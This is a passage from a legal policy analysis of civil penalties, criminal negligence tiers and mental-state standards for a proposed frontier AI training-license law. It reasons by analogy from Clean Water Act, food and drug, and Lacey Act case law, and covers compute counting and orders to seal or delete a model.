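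Anadarko took no part in running the well, and the court used its discretion to set the company's penalty at $159 million, less than 5% of the $3.5 billion maximum, or about $50 a barrel. That is still a lot to take from a company the court had found free of negligence. André, who worked on the government's case, defends such penalties because they push investors to choose and supervise their partners carefully. A licensing law should say whether it means to put the same pressure on a developer's investors and cloud providers. If it doesn't, only the company that directs the training should owe the penalty.

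BP also argued that it should not face the higher maximum for its employees' gross negligence unless the company itself had authorized or approved it. Barbier disagreed. Before 1990, the higher penalty applied only to misconduct within the "privity and knowledge" of the owner or operator, which in practice meant that someone fairly senior had to be involved. Congress removed those words in 1990. But Barbier held that the same employees' conduct did not make BP liable for punitive damages under the maritime law that applies in that part of the country. The drafters of an AI bill can avoid this dispute by stating that gross negligence by any employee working on the run counts as the company's.

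The case also exposed a weakness in penalties that depend on a number. A senior BP executive gave Congress false information about the flow while the well was still leaking. BP's public estimate was 5,000 barrels a day, but government and independent scientists later concluded that the rate had been more than 60,000. EPA avoids this problem when deciding whether a spill is illegal at all, by checking whether the oil leaves a visible sheen on the water. André quotes a 1973 appeals court decision that preferred this test because a numerical one "may spawn an incentive to be inaccurate".

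A license threshold has to be numerical, and there is no visible sign when a training run passes 10^26 operations. The law could presume that a run passed the threshold if the chips assigned to it could have done so in the time it lasted, and let the developer rebut this with reliable logs. A company would then gain nothing by keeping poor records.

### Who may impose the penalty

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in most federal suits of the kind that English common-law courts used to hear. In *Tull v. United States* (1987), the government sued a Virginia property developer for filling wetlands, and the trial judge refused him a jury. The Supreme Court held that a defendant in a Clean Water Act penalty suit can have a jury decide whether he is liable, but that Congress may leave the amount of the penalty to the judge.

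Under a strict liability tier, the jury would have to decide only whether the training run passed the threshold without a license. *Tull* did not concern a maximum penalty that rises with fault, such as the one in section 311, so a cautious drafter would also let the jury decide whether the developer was grossly negligent.

Many agencies impose penalties without going to court. The Supreme Court restricted this in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), which held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use an in-house proceeding to penalize someone for securities fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) says the Court gave the most weight to the punitive purpose of civil penalties. The Court also noted that securities fraud closely resembles common-law fraud. Training without a license has no similar common-law counterpart, so an AI agency could argue that its penalties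 fall under the exception for "public rights", which covers matters such as immigration and revenue collection. But the Court warned against reading that exception too broadly, and Congress would be unwise to rely on it.

The Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) penalty procedure is a safer model. In 2024 the FCC ordered four phone companies to pay penalties of $12 million to $80 million over their handling of customers' location data. The companies paid and then sued, citing *Jarkesy*. One appeals court agreed with AT&T that the procedure was unconstitutional, while two others upheld the orders against its competitors. In June 2026 the Supreme Court sided with the FCC by eight votes to one. It reasoned that the orders are not binding. A company can refuse to pay, and the Justice Department must then sue within five years and prove the whole case again before a jury.

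The penalties that EPA imposes for oil spills without going to court look more like those in *Jarkesy*. Under the U.S. Code's *Oil and hazardous substance liability* (2020), once an order is final, a company that doesn't pay owes interest, legal fees and an extra 20% every quarter, and it can't dispute the penalty when the government sues to collect. A bill that copied this procedure would invite a constitutional challenge.

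The FCC's procedure has drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may now refuse to pay, and the Justice Department may not have the time or the will to sue them all. Congress could give the AI agency its own power to sue. The FCC also can't hold an unpaid order against a company in other proceedings. If Congress copied that rule, the AI agency could not refuse a developer's next license merely because of an unpaid order, though the bill could let the agency examine the facts behind the order.

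### When a civil penalty counts as criminal punishment

A court can find that a penalty is criminal even if it is labeled civil in the law. The government would then have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, and it could not also prosecute the company for the same offense.

The leading case is *Hudson v. United States* (1997). A federal banking regulator had fined several Oklahoma bankers and barred them from the industry, and prosecutors later charged them over the same loans. The bankers argued that this was a second punishment, but the Supreme Court disagreed and let the prosecution proceed. Under *Hudson*, a court first asks whether Congress meant the sanction to be civil. If so, the court will treat it as criminal only on "the clearest proof" that it is punitive in purpose or effect. Among other things, the court considers whether the sanction depends on the offender's mental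 state, whether it serves a purpose besides punishment, and whether it is excessive for that purpose.

Strict liability makes a penalty look less like a criminal one, because it applies regardless of mental state. The Court made this point about the bankers' fines, even though the regulator had considered good faith in setting the amounts. A higher civil tier for gross negligence would lose that advantage but would probably still count as civil. BP received a criminal sentence and paid a civil penalty for the same spill. Congress would run a greater risk if it set a civil penalty so large that it had no connection with the violation.

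The distinction also affects reporting. In *United States v. Ward* (1980), an oil operator reported a spill, as the law required, and the Coast Guard fined him $500. He argued that the government had forced him to incriminate himself, but the Supreme Court held that the penalty was civil. Today, section 311 bars prosecutors from using such a report against an individual in a criminal case, except for perjury or false statements. Anyone in charge of a facility who knows of an illegal spill and fails to report it immediately can go to prison for up to five years. A licensing law could give developers good reason to come forward by copying this arrangement, with a modest penalty for crossing the threshold by mistake and a felony for knowingly hiding that they had crossed it.

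### Orders to stop, seal or delete

A fine may not end a violation. Radio Ink's *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect* describes a man who has broadcast without a license since at least 2012, despite FCC orders against him dating back to 2013. He disputes only his ability to pay. One pirate radio station is weak evidence about large companies, but they too may decide that a violation is worth the fine. The agency therefore needs power over the training run and the model, and should be able to use that power without proving fault, because a model may be just as dangerous if its developer made an honest mistake.

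Halting the run is the most urgent of these powers. Like section 309, section 311 lets the government issue orders without going to court, but when a spill may pose an "imminent and substantial threat". An AI agency should have the same power, since the example run completes more than 3 × 10^24 operations every day. Developers save their progress regularly, so they can resume a paused run without starting over. But a mistaken order that idled the chips for a week could cost the company about $39 million, so the company should get a hearing within days. The Supreme Court held in *Sackett v. EPA* (2012) that landowners can challenge EPA's compliance orders in court without waiting for the agency to sue, and developers would probably have the same right.

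If the run has already finished, the agency can order the company to seal the model, which means locking the files that contain it and not using or copying them until the agency has reviewed the model. In a rough parallel, Section 311 lets the government keep a ship in port if its owner may owe a penalty, and release it once the owner posts a bond. A bond from an AI company should secure only the payment of the penalty, because money would be a poor substitute for a safety review.

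Deletion is much harsher, because nobody can undo it. Section 311 goes nearly as far by allowing the government to destroy a vessel that is leaking oil "if necessary". A precedent in AI is the Federal Trade Commission's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage company, which required the company to delete facial-recognition models built with its users' photos. For unlicensed training, deletion should wait until the agency has refused a license and the company has lost its appeal. The order should also cover backups and any smaller models trained on the original's answers, or the company could keep much of what it was supposed to lose.

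Finally, the agency could suspend the developer's other licenses. This makes sense if the applications for those licenses relied on the same faulty meter. Suspending unrelated licenses after an honest error would hurt customers without making anyone safer, so the law should require the agency to find that the developer's other reports are unreliable before suspending other licenses.

### A careful developer with a faulty meter

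Suppose the company in the example had not meant to pass the threshold. It uses the same chips at the same speed but plans to stop at 9 × 10^25 operations, 10% below the limit. An outside firm has tested its meter, but a hidden software fault makes the meter miss one operation in five, so when it reads 9 × 10^25 the true count is 1.125 × 10^26. The run lasts about 34 days and costs about $188 million. Comparing the reading with the number of chips might not reveal the fault, because the chips would just seem to be running at 32% of their peak speed instead of 40%. A routine inspection finds the error a month later, and the company reports it the same day.

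The company is still liable. At the Clean Water Act's 2025 rate, the maximum penalty for 34 days would be about $2.3 million. If a judge imposed the same share of the maximum that Anadarko paid, the company would owe about $105,000, which is less than the cost of half an hour of its computing. Basing the penalty on excess operations would also favor the company, because its run overshot by only one-sixteenth as much as the run in the original example.

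Section 309, in EPA's copy of the text, treats a "single operational upset" that breaks several pollution limits at once as a single violation. As a further protection, a licensing law could likewise count one hidden meter fault as a single violation, even if it affected several runs.

The model is worth far more to the company than the penalty. The agency should have the model sealed at once and let the company make a late application, judged by the same standards as any other. If the safeguards pass, the company can use the model. If they fail, it loses $188 million of work through no fault of its own. That is harsh, but the alternative is to release a model that the agency would have refused to license. The law can limit the wait by giving the agency a deadline, perhaps 60 days, to decide.

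## Deciding whether negligence should be a crime

The company with the faulty meter had taken every reasonable precaution. Another company might have no meter at all and pass the threshold because nobody was counting. A felony for knowing violations would not cover it, but calling its run an honest mistake would be too generous. Congress could respond to this kind of carelessness in four ways:

- create no crime and rely on civil penalties, as export-control law does;
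- make ordinary negligence a misdemeanor, as the Clean Water Act does;
- make only gross negligence a misdemeanor;
- make unlicensed training a misdemeanor whatever the developer's mental state, as food and drug law does for contaminated food.

### Ordinary negligence: *Hanousek* and *Pruett*

Edward Hanousek was the roadmaster of a railroad that runs from Skagway, Alaska, into Canada. In May 1994 he took over a project to quarry rock from an embankment 200 feet above the Skagway River. A high-pressure oil pipeline ran close to the surface, within a few feet of the tracks. The contractor had already covered about 300 feet of it with railroad ties, sand and gravel, the customary protection near heavy machinery. After Hanousek took charge, nobody protected any more of the pipeline along the roughly 1,000-foot work site, except with a movable platform for the backhoe. On the evening of October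 1, while Hanousek was off duty at home, the backhoe operator drove off the platform to clear fallen rocks from the track and struck an uncovered stretch of the pipeline. Between 1,000 and 5,000 gallons of heating oil reached the river.

A jury convicted Edward Hanousek of negligently discharging oil and acquitted him of conspiring to mislead the Coast Guard. The judge sentenced him to six months in prison, six months in a halfway house and a $5,000 fine. On appeal, Hanousek argued that a conviction required a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, as under the Model Penal Code. Judge Thompson (1999) rejected this argument in *United States of America v. Edward Hanousek, Jr*. The Clean Water Act does not define "negligently", so he gave the word its ordinary meaning. He also pointed out that Congress had written "gross negligence" into section 311 when it wanted a higher standard. He added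 that the jury could convict Hanousek only for his own carelessness, not for the backhoe operator's. One of the three judges planned to dissent.

Thompson also held that the Constitution allows Congress to punish ordinary negligence in a "public welfare" law. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws* explains that public welfare offenses involve hazardous devices or substances, and that courts may accept weaker proof of knowledge for them. In Thompson's view, anyone working beside a high-pressure oil pipeline should expect strict regulation.

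The Supreme Court (2000) declined to hear the case, and Justice Thomas (2000), joined by Justice O'Connor, dissented from that refusal in *Hanousek v. United States*. He did not think the Clean Water Act was a public welfare law, because it also applies to people using "standard equipment" for ordinary industrial work, and he was reluctant to expose countless construction workers to heavier criminal liability. He took no position on whether Hanousek's constitutional claim was right. His objection has less force against a licensing law for frontier AI, because reserving 98,000 chips for three months, unlike using a backhoe, is not everyday work and requires approval from senior managers.

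Other appeals courts have agreed with Thompson about the meaning of "negligently". Judge Lucero (2005) restored the conviction of David Ortiz, who had poured chemical waste down a toilet that drained into the Colorado River. The trial judge had acquitted Ortiz on the theory that he was guilty only if he knew where the toilet drained. By the appeals court's reasoning, a developer could be negligent without knowing that its run had passed the license threshold.

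The Fifth Circuit's *United States of America v. J. Jeffrey Pruett* (2012) concerned the head of a company with 28 wastewater plants in Louisiana. On each count, the jury could choose between a knowing violation, a negligent one and acquittal. It convicted Pruett of several knowing violations and one negligent one, the latter for running a plant where an inspector found about four feet of sludge in a chamber that normally holds none. He received concurrent sentences of 21 months for the knowing violations, which were felonies, and 12 months for the negligent one, a misdemeanor. The court held that "negligently" plainly means ordinary negligence. Because Congress had specified the required mental state, the court saw no need to decide whether the Act was a public welfare law, the issue that troubled Thomas.

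Pruett's lawyers relied on a 2007 decision by a federal trial judge in New Jersey in a case against Atlantic States Cast Iron Pipe. But that judge had criticized only part of Thompson's reasoning and applied ordinary negligence anyway. No federal appeals court appears to have required gross negligence under section 309, so a bill that says only "negligently" will probably cover ordinary carelessness.

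If Congress wants to punish only gross negligence, it will have to say so and define the term. Bloomberg Law's *Simple Negligence and Clean Water Act Criminal Liability* notes that courts treat simple and gross negligence as differing in degree rather than in kind, so the line between them is open to dispute. For example, two tanks at a Citgo refinery in Louisiana failed after a 2006 rainstorm. According to the legal research site Midpage, the trial judge found repeated maintenance failures but called them ordinary negligence and set a civil penalty of $6 million. The appeals court threw out that penalty. 600 Camp's *Guidelines for “clearly erroneous” review in setting a CWA fine* (2013) reports that the appeals court stressed how long Citgo had waited to fix the problem. On this view, a developer that trains for three months without a meter would look worse than one whose meter broke last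 week.

### Crimes with no mental state

Under the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, shipping adulterated or misbranded food or drugs is a misdemeanor punishable by up to one year in prison. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove any mental state. The crime becomes a felony if the offender intended to defraud or mislead, or has an earlier conviction under the Act.

Three cases show how far this offense extends. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a small Buffalo company bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label, and some were adulterated or misbranded. The jury convicted Joseph Dotterweich, the company's president, but not the company. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction five to four, accepting that the law could burden a person who was "otherwise innocent" but stood in a "responsible relation to a public danger".

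*United States v. Park* (1975) involved a much larger company, Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to its president, John Park. When he asked his staff, they told him the local manager was dealing with the problem, but a second inspection still found rodents. The jury convicted Park, and the judge fined him $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because Park had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. An officer can avoid conviction by showing that he was "powerless" to prevent the violation.

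The penalties were harsher in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016). Jack DeCoster owned an Iowa egg company, and his son Peter helped run it. In 2010 its eggs caused a salmonella outbreak that may have sickened about 56,000 people. Both men pleaded guilty to the misdemeanor. The government did not claim they had known the eggs were contaminated, but the judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. A divided appeals court upheld the sentences. The case for prison still depended partly on carelessness, because one judge in the majority thought the law required at least negligence and that the DeCosters had been negligent. The dissenting judge objected to prison without proof of a guilty mind.

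These cases apply the responsible corporate officer doctrine, under which a manager can be convicted because he or she had the authority to prevent the violation. Section 309(c)(6) of the Clean Water Act adds "any responsible corporate officer" to the people its criminal provisions cover. In *United States v. Iverson* (1998), an appeals court held that an officer falls within that term if he or she has the authority to control the polluting activity, even without using it.

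It is less clear whether such an officer must also have the mental state that section 309 requires. The jury in *Iverson* had to find that the officer knew about the discharges. But in *United States v. Brittain* (1991), another appeals court suggested that an employee's negligence or willfulness could count as the officer's own because of the officer's position. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon warns that this provision and the negligence offense may make it easier to prosecute conduct not traditionally considered criminal.

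A licensing law should state that an officer is guilty only if they personally had the required mental state. Otherwise, a chief executive could go to prison because an engineer forgot to update a spreadsheet.

### "Due care" in the Lacey Act

The Lacey Act bans trade in illegally taken wildlife, fish and plants. A person commits a misdemeanor if they knowingly import, sell or otherwise deal in such goods and "in the exercise of due care should know" that the goods were illegal. The maximum penalty is one year in prison and a $10,000 fine. If the person actually knew the goods were illegal, the offense can be a felony carrying up to five years in prison.

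This wording may suit a training license better than section 309's single word "negligently", because it separates what the defendant must actually know from what he should have known with due care. A licensing law could apply to anyone who knowingly trains a model and should know, with due care, that the run will pass the threshold without a license.

The Lacey Act standard also varies with expertise. A 1981 Senate report gave the example of a reptile from Australia, which restricts reptile exports. A zoo curator who buys one should check for permits, but the airline carrying it may not know enough to ask unless somebody alerts it. Similarly, a court could expect more from a frontier developer than from the cloud company that rents it chips.

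Prosecutors have used the offense against large companies. In 2015 the flooring retailer Lumber Liquidators pleaded guilty to four due-care misdemeanors and a felony for false import declarations. The charges concerned wood that included timber illegally logged in Russia's Far East. The company agreed to pay about $13 million in all.

### The objection that careless people are not criminals

The main moral objection to making negligence a crime is that a careless person has not chosen to do wrong. The legal scholar Jerome Hall argued in 1963 that negligence should have no place in criminal law for roughly this reason. But the philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought punishing carelessness could be fair if the person was able to take precautions and had a fair chance to do so. Hart's argument is persuasive for a company with hundreds of engineers, but less so for a junior employee whom nobody told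 about the threshold.

President Trump (2025), in *Executive Order 14294*, addressed the related complaint that people can't know all the regulations they could be prosecuted for breaking. He made it federal policy to disfavor criminal enforcement of regulations and to focus on people accused of knowing that their conduct was unlawful. He told agencies to consider civil rather than criminal enforcement for strict liability offenses. Agencies also had to list their criminal regulations within a year, with the penalties and required mental state for each. Any new criminal regulations were to specify the mental state required for every element of the offense.

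The order would not prevent Congress from making negligence a crime. It covers violations of agency regulations that are treated as crimes, not crimes that Congress defines in a statute. It also exempts laws related to national security, which might include AI licensing. A later president could revoke it. But many of a licensing law's details, such as how to count operations, would probably be in regulations. Prosecutors could also choose not to use a negligence tier if the administration disliked it.

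The order's factors for referring cases to prosecutors would not necessarily favor a developer. Under the order, agencies should consider the risk of harm, what the violator stood to gain, its expertise, and whether it knew about the rule. A frontier developer has more expertise than a railroad's construction manager and much more to gain.

Agencies have responded mainly with guidance and lists. Liskow's *EPA and Other Agencies Publish Guidance on Referrals* says the guidance shares the aim of reserving criminal enforcement for reckless, intentional and serious conduct that ordinary people would consider criminal. The Department of Justice (2026) listed 62 criminal regulatory offenses in April. Liskow's *EPA Releases Report on Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (2026) says EPA published its own list in May, which includes offenses under the Clean Water Act. Orrick's *CFPB and OCC release lists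 of criminal regulatory offenses* (2026) reports that two federal financial regulators published theirs the same day.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) found 26 offenses. Seven, all at the Food and Drug Administration, were strict liability offenses, and one elsewhere in the department required negligence. Three had no defined mental state, which the department said might confuse companies and enforcement staff. It promised to evaluate alternatives to strict liability "where appropriate", but Congress would have to amend the food and drug statute to remove its strict liability misdemeanor.

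Beveridge & Diamond's *What the New Executive Order on “Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations” Means* predicts fewer environmental prosecutions, concentrated on intentional misconduct. But negligence cases have not disappeared. EPA's enforcement page, which links to material on the order, lists an Ohio dairy worker sentenced for a negligent discharge that killed fish for miles. It also lists an Ohio company that pleaded guilty to negligent endangerment after a chemical release and an explosion in which a worker died.

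Congress has considered two related bills. The House took up one of them, the Count the Crimes to Cut Act, on December 1, 2025 (Congressional Record, *Count the Crimes to Cut Act*, 2025), and passed it. According to *Reps. Roy, McBath, Biggs, and Cohen Celebrate Passing Bipartisan Legislation*, from Congressman Roy's office, the bill would require the attorney general to report the elements, penalties, required mental state and recent number of prosecutions for every federal crime.

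The Mens Rea Reform Act could have more effect on a licensing law. Congress Docket's *Mens Rea Reform Act of 2025* explains that prosecutors would generally have to prove knowledge for any offense whose text does not specify a mental state. The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill in June 2025. The bill would not affect an offense that specifies negligence, but if Congress meant an offense to require no mental state and simply left it out of the text, prosecutors could have to prove knowledge.

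### The case for criminal negligence

Defenders of criminal negligence usually start with deterrence. In *United States v. Balint* (1922), which Thompson quotes, the Supreme Court said that a legislature might punish a negligent seller of dangerous goods "in order to stimulate proper care". The threat of prison can't deter a person from taking a risk he hasn't noticed, but it may persuade him earlier to buy a meter, assign someone to read it and ask for the results.

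This argument is stronger when no later payment could repair the harm. If someone steals a dangerous model and shares copies of it, no court order will recover every copy. A large civil penalty may not help either, because the company's shareholders bear most of the cost and the managers who failed to count may keep their jobs. Criminal liability would expose those managers to punishment themselves.

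Carelessness also undermines self-reporting, because a company that never counts the operations in its training run has no reason to apply for a license or report a violation. That run is as hard for the agency to detect as one that a company deliberately hides.

Federal law already punishes some negligence severely. The judges in *Pruett* cited a statute under which a ship's captain whose ordinary negligence kills someone can go to prison for up to ten years. But that offense requires a death, whereas an unlicensed training run may hurt nobody, and the agency may be able to seal the model before anyone uses it. The possibility of irreversible harm is therefore a better argument for a short maximum sentence for serious carelessness than for a long one, or for any prison term for minor carelessness.

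### What carelessness looks like in a training run

The clearest sign of negligence would be that a developer kept no running total of its training operations. Adding up a day's operations takes little work, because the software that manages the chips already records how many are running and for how long. The total should include every data center and, if the law counts it, any work repeated after a failure.

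A developer should also forecast the run's total compute before starting and have someone outside the training team review the figure. One way to forecast it is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. The 98,000 chips in the example run pass the threshold on day 30, and they could not pass it before day 12 even at their full theoretical speed. A company that books them for ten days therefore doesn't need a detailed forecast, but one that books them for 90 days has an obvious reason to check.

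A second method uses the design of the model. For many language models, a common approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the small pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10^26 operations, the same as the example run. A large gap between the two forecasts would be a reason to look for a mistake.

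The third sign is that nobody has the job of checking whether a license is necessary. The training team may think the lawyers are watching the threshold, while the lawyers wait to hear from the training team. The company should give one person this job and the authority to stop the run. Without that authority, a junior employee given the job could become a scapegoat.

### Who decides what reasonable care is

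Prosecutors could show fairly easily that Hanousek had been careless, because builders customarily covered pipelines near heavy machinery and his own contractor had already covered part of this one. Frontier developers have few shared customs of this kind, and much of what they do is secret. A jury would have to rely on experts, many of whom would work for the defendant or its competitors.

Custom does not settle whether someone was negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that their crews could have avoided if they had heard the weather reports by radio. Few tugs then carried reliable radios, but Judge Learned Hand found the owners at fault because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. That was a civil case, and sending an engineer to prison for following her industry's usual practice would be harsher.

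Beveridge & Diamond recall that Justice Kavanaugh raised a similar concern in October 2024 about prison terms under the Clean Water Act for people whose duties were unclear. San Francisco was then challenging permit terms that made it responsible for the quality of the water receiving its sewage. In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that EPA could not impose such terms and had to specify what the city must do.

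A licensing statute should likewise list the basic steps: a reviewed forecast, a daily total, and a named person with authority to stop the run. The agency could then set technical details by regulation, such as how to count repeated work, and revise them as training methods change. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models are a starting point, since they describe both ways of estimating operations and accept a 30% error margin. With that margin, a run forecast to use more than about 7.7 × 10^25 operations could exceed the threshold, so the agency could require closer measurement from that point. The hidden fault that made a meter miss one operation in five would be within the margin, so failing to catch it with a second estimate would not by itself be negligent.

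Following the listed steps should protect a developer from a negligence charge unless it had a specific reason to doubt its figures. The effect of skipping them needs more careful drafting, because a judge in a criminal trial generally can't tell the jury that it must presume negligence from a missing meter. Congress could avoid this problem by defining the offense as unlicensed training by someone who seriously failed to take the required steps.

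### A developer that kept no running total

Suppose the company in the example planned to stop after 24 days, at about 8 × 10^25 operations. The results kept improving, so the head of training extended the run several times, until it had lasted 90 days and used 3 × 10^26 operations. Nobody kept a running total, reviewed the original forecast or was responsible for licensing. Nobody raised a doubt either, so there is no evidence of recklessness.

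Two other developers help show where the four rules differ. One counted carefully and planned to stop at 9.5 × 10^25, but an engineer forgot to include three days of work in the count, so the true total was about 1.05 × 10^26. The other is the careful developer with the hidden meter fault.

| Rule for carelessness | No running total | Three days left out | Hidden meter fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crime | Civil penalty | Civil penalty | Civil penalty |
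| Misdemeanor for ordinary negligence | Misdemeanor | Possibly a misdemeanor | Civil penalty |
| Misdemeanor for gross negligence | Very probably a misdemeanor | Civil penalty | Civil penalty |
| Misdemeanor with no mental state | Misdemeanor | Misdemeanor | Misdemeanor |

If negligence is not a crime, the company that kept no running total would owe at most about $6.2 million at the Clean Water Act's 2025 rate, and the head of training would owe nothing.

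An ordinary negligence rule modeled on section 309 would cost the company little more, but it would expose the head of training, who repeatedly extended the run without asking for a total, to up to a year in prison. The difficulty is that a prosecutor could also charge the engineer who forgot three days, even though she made an ordinary mistake in an otherwise careful system.

A misdemeanor that requires no mental state is the easiest to prove, but it would make someone at the company with the hidden meter fault a criminal. That person might avoid conviction under *Park* by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation, but only after facing a criminal charge. Food companies accept this risk as part of selling something people eat. For a missing license, civil penalties and the power to seal the model protect the public without exposing blameless people to criminal charges.

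Gross negligence is the best of the four rules, provided the statute lists the steps a developer must take. It would cover a head of training who extended a run to more than three times its planned length without a count, and leave the engineer's slip to civil enforcement. Prosecutors could also offer it as a lesser charge in plea negotiations, as they often do with negligence under the Clean Water Act.

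The chief executive's liability would depend on what she had arranged. If she had set up a counting system and the head of training ignored it, she would not be grossly negligent merely because she was in charge. If she had approved a $500 million run without asking anyone to check whether it needed a license, a jury could convict her for her own failure.

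## Drawing the felony line at recklessness, knowledge or willfulness

A misdemeanor for gross negligence covers a head of training who never asked for a compute count. A manager who saw the count, or saw a real chance that it would pass the threshold, is more blameworthy, and a year in prison may be too little to deter him. Congress has to decide how much such a manager must have known for his crime to be a felony.

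In the table's example, the company has no license for the training run, and the defendant is the manager who approved the run. Anyone guilty under one row would also be guilty under every row above it.

| Where felonies begin | What the prosecutor must prove about the manager | Who is guilty | Who escapes the felony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recklessness | He consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustified risk that the run would pass 10^26 operations | A manager who hears that the run may pass the threshold and takes the chance | A manager who never noticed the risk |
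| Knowledge | He knew that the run would pass 10^26 operations and that the company had no license | A manager who knows both facts but thinks the law doesn't apply | A manager who thought the run would probably stay below the threshold |
| Willfulness | He also knew that the training was unlawful | A manager who has read the law and trains anyway | A manager who honestly misreads the law |

### Knowledge of facts and knowledge of law

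The leading case on the word "knowingly" in regulatory crimes is the Supreme Court's *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.* (1971). The company had shipped sulfuric acid and another dangerous acid without the words "Corrosive Liquid" that a federal regulation required on the shipping papers. The statute allowed up to a year in prison for anyone who "knowingly violates any such regulation". The trial judge dismissed the charge because it did not allege that the company knew about the regulation.

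The justices rejected that view by six votes to three. Justice Douglas read "regulation" as shorthand for the acts that the regulation forbade, so convicting the company required proof that it knew it was shipping acid, but not that it knew the papers needed a label. A shipper who honestly thought the tank held distilled water would be innocent. Douglas added that if the government regulated pencils, dental floss or paper clips, convicting people who knew nothing of the rules could raise constitutional problems, but that people who handle dangerous acids should expect rules.

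Justice Stewart objected that the decision would make a criminal of someone who ships one such package in a lifetime and trusts the carrier with the paperwork. He thought the decision would matter little to regular shippers, because jurors readily infer that people whose work requires knowing the rules do know them. In AI training, his objection would apply best to a junior engineer who starts the training run, knows there is no license, and assumes the lawyers have decided none is needed. Limiting the felony to people who direct or authorize the training would protect that engineer.

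### *Weitzenhoff* and *Ahmad*

The Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning to the Clean Water Act in *United States v. Weitzenhoff* (1994). Michael Weitzenhoff and Thomas Mariani managed a sewage plant near a surfing beach in Hawaii. When sludge began to build up in 1988, they could have had it trucked away, but they told two employees to pump it into the ocean, mostly at night and by a route that bypassed the plant's sampling equipment. About 436,000 pounds of solids reached the sea over 14 months. When inspectors followed up on complaints from lifeguards, the managers denied that anything was wrong.

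At trial, Weitzenhoff and Mariani admitted authorizing the discharges but said they believed the plant's permit allowed them. The judge told the jury that prosecutors did not have to prove the men knew they were breaking the law. The jury convicted them on six counts. Weitzenhoff received 21 months in prison and Mariani received 33. The appeals court upheld the convictions.

Five judges wanted the full court to rehear the case. Judge Kleinfeld, writing for them, accepted that the two men had probably known they were violating the permit, but pointed out that the jury did not have to decide this. The permit allowed 976 pounds a day, or about 410,000 pounds over the period, and he calculated that the plant had exceeded its limit by about 6%. Everyone who runs a sewage plant knows that it discharges sewage, so knowing this can't distinguish a felon from a lawful operator. He also found it odd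 that a careless violation was a misdemeanor while someone who had taken every care could be guilty of a felony. Carmichael, in a law review note, agreed that the court had made a serious mistake.

The Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Ahmad* (1996) concerned a gas station in Conroe, Texas, where water had leaked into an underground tank. An employee of a tank-testing company told the owner, Attique Ahmad, that emptying the tank himself would be dangerous and illegal. She testified that he replied, "Well, if I don't get caught, what then?" He rented a pump and pumped about 4,690 gallons of gasoline into the street and a manhole. Some of it reached the city's sewage plant, and the fire department had two schools evacuated because of the danger of an explosion.

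Ahmad's defense was that he thought he was pumping water. In listing what prosecutors had to prove, the judge applied "knowingly" only to "discharged," so jurors could have convicted him even if they believed him. The appeals court reversed his convictions. It held that prosecutors must prove knowledge of every element except those that only establish federal jurisdiction. It also held that the jury should have had the option of convicting him of a negligent violation instead.

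The courts disagree about whether felonies under the Clean Water Act are public welfare offenses, and lawyers often describe these decisions as a split. *Water Criminals* (2010), a law review comment, places a later decision from another appeals court on the side of *Weitzenhoff*. But the defendants claimed different kinds of mistake. Weitzenhoff and Mariani knew what they were pumping and said they had misread their permit, a mistake about the law, while Ahmad said he was mistaken about a fact. The Fifth Circuit drew this distinction itself and did not hold that Ahmad had to know his discharge was illegal.

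Developers could make either mistake. A manager whose meter reads 9 × 10^25 operations when the true count is 3 × 10^26 has made a mistake of fact, like the one Ahmad claimed. A company that holds a license for one run and wrongly believes it covers a second has misread its license, as the sewage managers said they had misread their permit. A court that followed both decisions would acquit the manager of a knowing felony and convict the company.

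### Why courts are reluctant to convict the unaware

The judges in *Ahmad* relied heavily on the Supreme Court's *Staples v. United States* (1994). Federal agents and local police had searched Harold Staples's home and found a rifle modified to fire automatically. Possessing an unregistered machine gun carried up to ten years in prison, and the statute mentioned no mental state. Staples testified that the rifle had never fired automatically while he had it. The trial judge refused to require proof that Staples knew it could, and the jury convicted him.

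The justices reversed, seven to two. Justice Thomas wrote that owning a gun was common and usually lawful, so the owner of an ordinary-looking rifle would have no warning that he was committing a felony. He took the long maximum sentence as a further sign that Congress had not meant to punish people who didn't know. He compared the case to imprisoning a driver whose car had started to exceed an emissions limit between inspections without his knowledge.

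Thomas also drew on *Liparota v. United States* (1985). The Court there required proof that a man knew his possession of food stamps was unauthorized, because the statute would otherwise have covered many people whose conduct seemed innocent. *Liparota* goes further than *Staples*, since knowing that something is unauthorized comes close to knowing the law. The Ninth Circuit declined to follow *Liparota* in *Weitzenhoff* because food stamps, unlike sewage, pose no danger to public health.

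A judge could compare a training run to the acid or to the rifle. Frontier developers, like acid shippers, should expect some regulation. But the rifle is the better comparison for the number of operations, because the fact that makes the conduct a crime may be hidden from the manager. Prosecutors should still be able to enforce the law if they must prove that the manager knew the number, because they can use chip bookings, daily totals and messages about the run as evidence.

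### Knowing that there is no license

Courts disagree more about whether the accused must know that they lack a permit. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a man who possessed hand grenades could be convicted without knowing they were unregistered. The Ninth Circuit took the same view of hazardous waste stored without a permit, but the Fifth Circuit has held in a similar case that the defendant must know "he has no permit".

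*United States v. Wilson* (1997) offers a useful compromise. The court reversed convictions for knowingly filling wetlands without a permit. It held that prosecutors had to prove the defendants knew they had no permit, but not that they knew they needed one. Someone who mistakes another document for a permit therefore has a defense.

The same approach would suit a training license. Suppose a manager starts training because he believes a colleague who says the license has arrived, when the agency has only acknowledged the application. He may have been careless, but he has not knowingly trained without a license.

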